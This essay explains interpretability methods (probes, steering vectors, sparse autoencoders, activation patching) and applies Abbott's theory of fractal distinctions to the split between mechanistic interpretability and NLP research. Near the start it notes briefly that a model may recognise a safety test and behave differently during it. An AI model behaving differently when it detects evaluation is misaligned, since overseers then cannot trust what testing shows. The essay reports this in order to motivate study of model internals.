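# Recursive splits within interpretability research

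## What do interpretability researchers do?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains why a model behaves as it does, mostly by studying what happens inside it. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI model's program by hand. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, and training produces millions or billions of numbers that together let the model translate, write code or hold a conversation. Anyone with access to the model can look at these numbers, but it is much harder to work out what they do.

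Interpretability researchers broadly agree that testing a model from the outside has limits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers on a test using quite different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. Researchers have repeatedly disagreed, however, about how to study a model's internals and how much understanding to aim for.

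### Weights, layers and activations

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model receives. Its activations are the numbers it computes at its layers while processing a particular text, so they change when the text does. The small GPT-2 model used in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) has 117 million weights, and its activation vector at each token holds 768 numbers.

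Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that a pronoun can draw on the noun it refers to. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. If h is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

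and passes h″ on. Each part adds its output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and this makes it possible to ask what each component contributed.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Some neurons, which are units with one activation number each, stand for one thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mention neurons in image models that respond to curves, but report that neurons that stand for one thing seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply assume that each neuron has one meaning. Neurons in the brain can also respond to more than one thing. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical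 theory of superposition*, mention the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also fired for Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow.

Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents, often as a direction in its activations. On this picture an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The definition remains unsettled. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards calling a feature any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature should change what the model does.

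A model can hold more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately by training small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

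This is useful because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, keeps interference low. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. If red, green and blue are placed at equal angles in a plane, a dark red lands on the same point as a medium salmon, which mixes all three. If at most two of the three can be present at a time, each point stands for only one colour.

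Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. Some features also seem to lie along curves or more complicated shapes rather than along a single direction.

In addition to features, which describe what a model represents, researchers study circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard small example is a pair of attention heads (attention units that work side by side with others in a layer) that continues repeated patterns. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the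 procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers pick a task, treat the network as a graph of components, and swap activations between contrasting inputs to find which components matter. They then guess what each component does and test the guess. A good circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task and includes every important component but no unnecessary ones.

### Three operations on activations

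A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for politeness, a researcher labels some texts as polite or not, runs the model on them, saves the activations from one layer, and fits the classifier to the labelled vectors. The model itself does not change. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, and training sets the vector w and the number b. The dot product w · h multiplies the matching entries of w and h and adds the results, and g turns the score w · h + b into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, g can be the logistic function, which maps a score s to the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A probe can only detect a property that the researcher has chosen in advance.

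A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. One popular recipe takes the average activation over texts that show the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over texts that show the opposite:

v = mean(h, wanted) − mean(h, unwanted)

While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with

h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. The weights stay as they were.

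A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, separate network, which learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. It first computes a strength for every feature in its set, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, each entry of z is the strength of that feature, and z is usually several times longer than h. Training looks for the matrices that make the following quantity small on average over a great many activations:

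‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. The canonical version penalises the total strength of the active features because their number, though a more direct measure of sparsity, gives no slope for training to follow. Researchers also hold each column of W₂ to length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

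The result is a set of unnamed directions, or features. People or other language models then examine the texts that activate each feature most strongly and suggest a description.

### An invented example

Suppose a tiny model has activation vectors of two numbers and represents three features: politeness in the direction (1, 0), French in the direction (0, 1), and food in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). It processes a line from a French recipe. French and food are each present at strength 5, and politeness is absent. The activation is

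5 × (0, 1) + 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, 1)

A politeness probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives this activation a score of −3, which the logistic function turns into a 5 per cent probability that the text is polite. Nothing in the recipe is rude, but the food direction happens to point partly away from the politeness direction, and this interference accounts for the entire −3.

For a steering vector, suppose polite texts have the average activation (2, 1) and blunt ones (−1, 1). The difference is v = (3, 0). Adding it at strength α = 2 gives

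(−3, 1) + 2 × (3, 0) = (3, 1)

and the probe's estimate jumps to 95 per cent. Whether the model now *writes* more politely is a separate matter. It depends on what the later layers do with that direction.

A sparse autoencoder that has learned the three directions could describe the original activation, (−3, 1), in many ways. Three of them compare as follows when λ = 0.1.

| Politeness | French | Food | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
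|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | (−3, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | (−3, 1) | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

The first two rows rebuild the activation perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is lower for the true description, five parts French and five parts food. The last row is the sparsest, but it misses most of the activation, so its error term is large.

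When a space has more features than dimensions, steering one feature disturbs those near it. Here, steering added 6 units of politeness to the French and the food, so all three features are now active, with a total strength of 16. But the resulting activation, (3, 1), is also 3 units of politeness plus 1 of French, a total of 4, and the penalty favours that description, which omits the food and most of the French. The later layers receive the same two numbers, so they cannot recover the food either.

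### Correlational and causal evidence

Probing evidence is correlational. A successful probe shows that a property can be read out of the activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several ways probing results can mislead. A probe may memorise its training examples, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting how much better the original does. In one experiment, researchers trained models on data in which a certain property never varied and so could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations.

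Causal evidence comes from changing the activations and watching the behaviour. One way is to delete a direction. If w is the direction a probe has learned, then

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

removes whatever part of h lies along it; in the invented example, (−3, 1) becomes (0, 1). Experiments of this general kind have pointed in different directions. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects. They concluded that probes can find information the model uses. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as parts of speech, and found that a property which probes read easily was not always one whose removal did much damage. The two findings are compatible. They mean that nobody can assume the answer for a new property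 without running the intervention.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic collected both kinds of evidence on one question in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Helping to defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465.

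In the first experiment, activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74). To test for causation, the researchers added an emotion vector to the activations on half of the activities and repeated the choices. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. These shifts are modest compared with the gap in scores between fraud and trust, but they go in the predicted direction. Across the 35 vectors tested, a vector's correlation with scores in the first experiment predicted its effect on scores in the second (r = 0.85).

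Causal evidence also has limits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked on average, but its effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. A deletion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Even when a steering vector works, it shows only that a direction has influence, not how the rest of the network produces the behaviour. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A purely correlational probe may be enough for monitoring a model, because it only has to raise an alarm at the right moments.

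### Three divisions

Around 2020, researchers who wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks circuit by circuit began to form a field separate from older work on probing and visualising networks. In 2023, advocates of top-down methods contrasted their approach with bottom-up work, which starts from a network's components. Top-down methods start from a high-level concept such as honesty and look for its direction across many neurons. In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team would now choose problems by their expected usefulness for safety, while Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for the ambitious goal of a near-complete account of how models compute.

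The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that academic fields, and the groups within them, keep splitting along the same few oppositions. Does interpretability follow this pattern, or did its researchers change direction because of their experimental results?

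## What does Abbott's theory predict?

Abbott wanted to explain why social scientists kept having the same arguments. One was between positivists, who think researchers can measure social reality, and interpretivists, who think social facts have no meaning outside the situations in which people act. The two sides often talked past each other, because work that looked positivist to one person looked interpretive to another. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2000), Abbott argued that disciplines keep returning to a stable set of oppositions instead of steadily progressing. Abbott's later essay *Después de Chaos. Auto similaridad en las ciencias sociales* (2016), published in Spanish translation, summarised the theory and added an account of when knowledge accumulates.

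### Fractal distinctions

A fractal is a shape that looks the same at every scale. A fern is one example, because its fronds look like small ferns and the leaves on them look like smaller ones. Mathematicians make another, the Cantor set, by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Without a scale, a viewer can't tell the whole set from a tiny piece of it.

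A fractal distinction is an opposition that reappears within each of its two sides. Abbott finds a famous example in Immanuel Kant, who separated pure reason, which deals with the natural world of causes, from practical reason, which deals with the moral world of free action. In later work Kant divided each side in the same way. Within pure reason, he contrasted natural science with statecraft, which uses knowledge of how people tend to behave to get things done. Within practical reason, he contrasted wholly free action with the limits that everyone must accept if everyone is to be free. These limits are the pure part of practical reason because they create something like a natural order in which freedom is possible.

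Social scientists divide their methods in the same way. Linear causal models are quantitative in both method and purpose. Clustering is quantitative in method but qualitative in purpose, because it aims to describe. Some qualitative researchers code and index cultural material to measure it, while others practise purely interpretive ethnography.

| Original side | Side within it | Kant | Research methods |
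|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, or quantitative | Pure, or quantitative | Natural science | Linear causal models |
| Pure, or quantitative | Practical, or qualitative | Statecraft | Clustering and scaling |
| Practical, or qualitative | Pure, or quantitative | The limits that make freedom possible | Coding of cultural data |
| Practical, or qualitative | Practical, or qualitative | Wholly free action | Interpretive ethnography |

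Abbott rejects reading the table as a single scale from top to bottom, using history and sociology as the example. Historians traditionally tell stories about particular events, while sociologists look for general causal rules. Some historians later adopted causal methods, and some sociologists began to explain events through narrative. In method, these historians ended up closer to quantitative social scientists than to most other historians, and these sociologists ended up closer to historians than to most other sociologists. On a single scale from narrative to causal, the two groups would have passed each other, yet both still identified with their original disciplines.

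Abbott says that social science has dozens of fractal distinctions. Of those he lists, pure versus applied is the closest to the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. If it works like Kant's distinction, a pure field will contain some researchers who want their work to be useful, and an applied field will contain some who want to understand things for their own sake.

### Divisions that are not fractal

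A fractal distinction uses the same dividing principle at every level. Fields can divide repeatedly without being fractal, because in a hierarchy the principle can change at each level, as when a library sorts its books by language, then by subject, then by author.

Differentiation is the ordinary subdivision of a field into specialties. Biology divided into evolution, ecology, genetics, microbiology and others, and genetics later gained a molecular branch, but all of these are still biology. If A is a field and B is its rival, differentiation divides A into A₁, A₂ and A₃, which have only A's qualities. In a fractal process, A separates from B and then divides into a part that resembles A and a part that resembles B.

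A group can also keep splitting at one extreme, which Abbott calls fractionation. This leaves small sects, each more committed to the same side of the opposition than most of the field. Examples include late twentieth-century American Marxism, with its vulgar, cultural and structural varieties, and the sociology of science in the 1980s. Abbott recounts in *Methods of Discovery* (2004) that sociologists of science competed over who believed that more things were social constructions, until the whole field was somewhat nervously pretending to doubt that anything was real.

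### How the cycle runs

The theory predicts a cycle. A field splits into A and B, the two sides fight, and B loses. A then has to deal with the subjects that B used to cover, so it takes over B's concerns and divides over them, a process called remapping. Members of both new groups still think of themselves as belonging to A. If the group that resembles B wins the next round, it has to take over A's concerns.

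The main example comes from American sociology. Consensus theorists asked why there was not more conflict in society, and looked for the answer in norms, rules and values, while conflict theorists asked why there was so much, and blamed oppressive institutions. Conflict theory won in the 1970s. Its supporters had found it easy to attack the idea of stable institutions while consensus theorists were there to defend it, but after winning they faced economists, who considered society a mirage produced by individual behaviour in markets. To answer the economists, the conflict theorists had to explain why social life is so stable, which meant taking over the consensus theorists' role in the wider contest with economics.

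Abbott thinks one turn of the cycle often takes about an academic generation. A few people write unconventional and interesting work, and their successors write systematic treatises and train graduate students. By then, researchers have used up the facts that fit the approach best. Less adventurous recruits apply it mechanically to new material, while others add variables or relax its assumptions to cover harder cases. Either way, the approach loses its original clarity, and young researchers who want to make a name for themselves take up the opposing side. Abbott mentions feminist scholarship as one exception that has lasted more than a generation.

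### Relative labels, rediscovery and scarcity

When the same opposition exists at many levels, a label such as "positivist" depends on who is being compared with whom. Most criminologists, for example, treated crime as a plain fact that they could count. In the 1950s, labelling theorists objected that committing an act doesn't make someone a criminal, because the person must also be caught, charged, convicted and sentenced, and many people escape at each step. The criminologists who did the counting had a similar but smaller argument among themselves. As Abbott tells it, Chicago's crime rate rose 83 per cent in one year in the early 1960s, and everyone knew that only the reporting procedures had changed. Some criminologists concluded that arrest figures were arbitrary and proposed surveying victims instead. They looked like constructionists, who think people create social facts as they interact,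 when compared with colleagues who trusted the arrest figures, but like realists when compared with the labelling theorists.

Abbott compares these labels to kinship terms. Any two researchers can use them to work out quickly how closely related their approaches are, but an outsider learns little from hearing that someone is a positivist. Relative labels are also useful in an argument. A researcher can try to absorb an opponent by pointing to a distant ancestor that both approaches share, or try to seem different by dwelling on a local disagreement and ignoring the wider field.

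Relative labels and remapping together explain why old ideas return as new. Each turn of the cycle changes the meaning of the basic terms, so younger researchers don't recognise an earlier idea under its earlier name. For example, Abbott thinks followers of Michel Foucault who wrote about "discourse" were rediscovering what the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann had called "symbolic universes". He considers the match inexact because Berger and Luckmann drew on phenomenology and the Foucauldians on literary theory. *Die Vielfalt soziologischen Erklärens und die (Un-)Vermeidbarkeit des Eklektizismus* (Adloff and Büttner, 2013), a German review of Abbott's work, quotes his remark that social science "consists mainly of rediscovering the wheel".

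Abbott thinks fractal cycles are more likely when resources are scarce, because differentiation needs money and jobs. In a growing field, a group that loses an argument can set up its own specialty, with its own positions and students, and the winners never have to take over its subjects. When the field isn't growing, the groups compete for the same positions. Advancement also becomes harder, which rewards researchers for novelty, whether real or imagined.

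### Which sciences does the theory cover?

Abbott's theory is about the social sciences, and he thinks even they accumulate some knowledge. He describes three levels. The bottom level consists of simple records, such as births, deaths and financial transactions, which accumulate easily. The middle level consists of approaches that last about a generation and accumulate real knowledge until they dissolve. The top level consists of very general starting points, such as the idea that society is only the interaction of independent individuals, or that all social life is conflict between groups. Each can support a long research tradition, but none can decisively refute the others, so nothing accumulates at this level.

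Abbott contrasts this with the natural sciences, where general theories cover narrower ones, which in turn cover facts. He says this picture is central to the ideology of science, though not necessarily to what most scientists do. Interpretability researchers run repeatable experiments on artificial systems, so they may have more in common with biologists than with sociologists. If their field turns out not to be fractal, Abbott could still be right about sociology.

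### Six tests

The theory gives six things to look for in the history of interpretability.

1. The same principle recurs. The opposition that divides a camp internally should be the one that separated the camp from its rival. This test is easy to pass by accident, because anyone with dozens of oppositions to choose from can usually find one that fits. It is only informative if the opposition is stated in advance and narrowly enough that some disputes would not match it. "Theory versus practice" would match almost any disagreement among researchers.

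2. It recurs on both sides. If only one camp keeps dividing, the process may be fractionation. If each camp divides over a different question, it is closer to a hierarchy or to differentiation.

3. The winners take over the losers' concerns. There has to be a defeat, meaning that one side loses researchers, funding or prestige. The winning side should then start working on questions it used to dismiss, keep its old name, and divide over them. Two groups that merely borrow each other's tools are not remapping.

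4. Labels are relative. The same person or piece of work should count as one thing beside some colleagues and as the opposite beside others. Confusion over a badly defined word isn't enough, because clearer definitions would end it.

5. Old ideas return as new. Researchers should present as original something that predecessors had already proposed under another name. A method that returns with credit to its inventors, because faster computers have made it practical, is a weaker case.

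6. Resources are scarce. There should be little growth in jobs and funding while the cycle runs. This is a condition for the pattern and no evidence of it. If a growing field simply divides into specialties, that is what Abbott would expect. If a growing field cycles anyway, the pattern is there but scarcity doesn't explain it.

The tests differ in importance. A field that fails the first two has no fractal distinction. Remapping is the mechanism behind the cycle, so without it repeated splits would need another explanation. Relative labels and rediscovered ideas are easier to find but are weaker evidence, since vague terminology and poor knowledge of the literature can also produce them.

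### What learning from evidence would predict

The rival explanation is that researchers change direction because of what they learn. If so, changes should follow results that bear on the choice. For example, a team might drop a method after a direct comparison shows that it performs worse than one that needs fewer resources. A change of direction is good evidence of learning if the team said beforehand which outcome would make it switch, but much weaker evidence if the team announced the new direction first and gathered supporting results afterwards. People who built their reputations on the old method should also switch, even though they have the most to lose by admitting that it failed.

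Independent groups should converge as well. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, looked for convergence in citation networks. They found that as scientists reach consensus, internal divisions matter less to the structure of the whole network. Their cases included the claims, now accepted as fact, that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Critics objected that the method counts hostile citations the same way as friendly ones. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that telling the two apart takes expert judgement, which the method was designed to do without. If the result holds generally, it is nearly the reverse of a fractal pattern, in which old divisions stay important by reappearing inside the surviving groups.

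Convergence is stronger evidence when the groups are more independent. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues studied bubbles in biomedical research, which are areas that attract inflated attention. They measured whether an area's ideas had spread widely enough for outsiders to evaluate them or had stayed within a small social and scientific circle. Cardiac stem cell research was a bubble that collapsed, while cancer immunotherapy kept growing. By the same reasoning, agreement among people who trained together and cite each other is weaker evidence than agreement among laboratories with little in common.

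Finally, Abbott's theory predicts that researchers will revive failed methods even when no one has fixed the original fault or shown that the first test was unfair, because an old approach gives ambitious newcomers an alternative to the dominant one. If the field is learning, failed methods should stay abandoned unless new results give one of those reasons to revive them.

### Observations that fit both accounts

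A field that changes direction after a bad result can still fit Abbott's theory, because his own cases include such sequences. Abbott describes research on stress from the 1960s to the 1980s, which first looked for a correlation between stressful events and unhappiness. The correlation was weak, so researchers added coping, theorising that people who cope well suffer less from the same events. The coping variables were weak too, and researchers began to ask subtler questions, such as when heavy drinking stops being a way of coping and becomes a symptom. Disappointing results prompted each change, but they didn't show where to go next. The researchers, who were strong positivists, turned to narrative and interpretation, the other side of a familiar opposition. It is therefore useful to ask of any change of direction whether the evidence favoured the new approach or only discredited the old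 one.

Popularity is also a poor guide. *Competition and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Wittenberg and Sterman, 1993) models competing scientific paradigms and finds that circumstances at a paradigm's launch largely determine its chances of becoming dominant. A method can therefore become popular because it appeared at the right time. How long a method survives is more informative, since stronger paradigms in the model lasted longer once they got through the early phase.

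A field that goes round in circles for a time can still learn. Shwed and Bearman classify research on smoking in the 1950s as cyclical, because it stagnated around old questions, yet scientists eventually agreed that smoking causes cancer. Disagreement can also last when there is a truth to be found. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* reports a computer simulation in which agents started in as many as 15 groups, all at the same distance from the truth. The simulated field counted as having reached consensus when 75 per cent of the agents held views within 0.05 units of the truth. Some runs had not reached consensus after 20,000 rounds, mostly those in which agents responded only weakly, and only to views near their own. Interpretability's divisions are a few years old, so their persistence alone is weak evidence that the field isn't learning.

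Methods that combine two sides fit both accounts too. If researchers are learning, we would expect them to keep whatever works, whichever side it comes from. Adloff and Büttner stress that Abbott also considers new combinations the most effective way to make progress. One of his examples is the work of the sociologist John Mohr and others, who applied positivist methods to cultural symbols, which mostly interpretivists had studied before. Abbott calls this a real advance, but it did not end the argument. Digital humanists who work in Mohr's tradition believe they are analysing the complexity of meaning, and interpretivists reply that counting words leaves the meaning out.

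## How did mechanistic interpretability become a separate community?

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, at a time when interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's output, such as the region of an X-ray behind a diagnosis of cancer. The usual versions rely on gradients. If s is the model's score for "cancer" and x is the brightness of one pixel, the importance of that pixel is roughly

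|∂s/∂x|

which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. The map shows where in the image the model was sensitive, but not what its layers computed there.

By 2020 many researchers distrusted saliency maps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term and the people who used it, cites seven critical papers from 2016 to 2020. It also quotes Olah's recollection that saliency maps had put off a senior colleague at Google Brain so much that the colleague declared "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would make such sceptics look again. At OpenAI, Olah used "mechanistic interpretability" for the different goal of working out how a network's weights implement algorithms.

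The work became public in March 2020 with the first article in a series called the Circuits thread. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed in *Zoom In* that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying single neurons and weights instead, for thousands of hours if necessary, much as biologists had begun to study cells under the microscope. One example was a family of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle. They tested this interpretation in seven ways. In one test, they rotated pictures of curves and watched one neuron gradually stop firing as the next one started. In another, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original. A saliency map can't be tested like that, so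 within computer vision the new name marked a real difference in method.

### The researchers who were already there

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had never depended much on saliency maps. Since about 2016 they had been probing networks for grammatical information, examining attention patterns, comparing the geometry of representations, and looking for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. Much of the early work concerned LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Barez and colleagues trace this research back to a 1991 study by Elman of how a small network's internal state changed as it read successive words.

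By 2020 this was an established field. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In July 2020, four months after *Zoom In*, the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. People who worked on images could easily miss all this. Saphra found that at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers in 2020 cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

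Olah and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language models. In their first report on transformers, they compared understanding a model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The community that formed around this work differed from the NLP researchers mostly in background. Many members joined from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought language models might pose an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case the findings helped others build dangerous systems.

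Many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from their forums because they weren't interested. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the division a historical accident. The movement had new goals when it began in computer vision, but when it moved to language, its researchers were continuing the work of an existing field they had no contact with.

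### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a model that explain at least part of how it turns input into output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply the narrow cultural sense by looking at how a paper's lead authors entered the field and whom they work with. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suspected in 2024 that the distinction was "mainly" one of "the authors' social network".

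Work can therefore count under one meaning and not under another:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's analysis of induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elazar's experiments on deleting parts of speech from activations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A mechanistic researcher's SAE features, described only from the texts that activate them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
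| An NLP researcher's probe, with no intervention | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP researcher's test that compares only inputs and outputs | No | No | No | Yes |

The second and third rows show the difficulty best. Elazar's group met the strict definition by intervening on a model's internals and measuring the effect, but its members belonged to the NLP community. The evidence for the SAE features is only correlational, yet most people would call the work mechanistic.

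The technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" widened partly because early definitions mentioned reverse engineering without specifying which methods qualified. Reverse-engineering a network requires looking inside it, so looking inside came to be enough. Some causality researchers would instead use the strictest definition, which requires a complete path from input to output, but people can disagree about what qualifies even then. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this definition would exclude the work on induction heads, which does not explain how a model recognises that it is in a repeated pattern. However, Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a 2022 guide that introduced many newcomers to the field, lists induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit.

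### Activation patching and ROME

Nanda's guide also contains the best-known case of inconsistent labelling, the names for activation patching. This method finds which activations matter for an answer. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the Eiffel Tower's location. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where in the model the information is.

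Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant of the method in their 2022 paper on ROME, which stands for Rank-One Model Editing. They added noise to the vectors for the words "Eiffel Tower", then restored activations one at a time to see which of them brought the right answer back. Having located the fact, they changed it. If W is the matrix of output weights in one MLP layer, the edit is

W′ = W + uvᵀ

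where u and v are two vectors chosen so that the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome while its other answers change as little as possible.

Nanda's guide lists activation patching among the core mechanistic techniques and credits the ROME paper with introducing it, but puts ROME itself under "Non-MI Techniques", together with probing and saliency maps. This is partly defensible, because the entry describes ROME as a tool for editing facts, and a researcher can edit a fact without explaining how the model recalls it. But the paper also used causal interventions to find where a model stores information, so it fits the narrow technical definition better than much of the work that the community called its own. Nanda acknowledged that the boundary was loose, writing that the field mostly "feels distinct" in its culture, its taste in research and the evidence its members care about.

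Even saliency maps, which the word "mechanistic" was coined to exclude, had a descendant in the field by 2023. Activation patching is slow because each activation needs its own run. Nanda proposed estimating the effects from a gradient instead:

change in s ≈ (h₁ − h₂) · ∂s/∂h

Here h₁ is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run, h₂ is the activation it would replace, and s measures how strongly the model favours "Paris". The derivative is the same kind used in a saliency map, but taken with respect to an internal activation instead of a pixel.

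### Complaints about reinvention

In 2023 the mechanistic community began publishing at academic conferences, and NLP researchers began to complain publicly that it was repeating their work. Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on representation engineering but objected that it ignored about five years of closely related research. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in another post, apart from those about the autoencoder, had already been published.

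Activation patching is the clearest case. Nanda's guide traced it to 2022, but Jesse Vig and colleagues had used it in a 2020 study of gender bias in language models. Atticus Geiger and colleagues also used it that year, in a paper at BlackboxNLP itself.

Sparse autoencoders are a more mixed case. Anthropic's 2023 results with them inspired many more papers, but the idea was older. NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse, interpretable word vectors since at least 2018, and Barez and colleagues point to research on sparse coding from 1996. Extracting features from the activations of a large transformer was still a new application, because an activation depends on all the text up to that point, whereas a word vector is the same wherever the word occurs.

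Mechanistic interpretability researchers also rediscovered the weaknesses of the old methods. By about 2019, several NLP researchers had begun to check their probes by intervening on the activations. In 2024, researchers were calling for the same check on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. If they had known the earlier literature, they could have used this check from the start.

Most of this evidence is tweets that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected. Both come from the NLP side, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda before publishing it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives a similar account of the clash but cites Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports the mechanistic side's reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour than the older methods had.

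### What was new about induction heads

Anthropic's March 2022 analysis of induction heads is the best support for that reply. Induction heads are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They work only if a head in an earlier layer has recorded, at each position, which token came before, so the mechanism needs at least two layers.

NLP researchers had already catalogued what individual attention heads do. In 2019, for example, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues described recurring attention patterns in the language model BERT. The new work explained how one head uses the output of another. Researchers first found this in toy transformers with two layers and no MLPs, but the explanation held well beyond them. Nanda reports that induction heads then turned up in every model with more than one layer that anyone had checked, including models of up to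 13 billion parameters.

Induction heads also form within a short period of training, during which the model's prediction error drops visibly faster. They matter for in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using text from much earlier in its input. Besides copying text, some induction heads help the model translate. When the current word appeared earlier in another language, they attend to the token that came after it.

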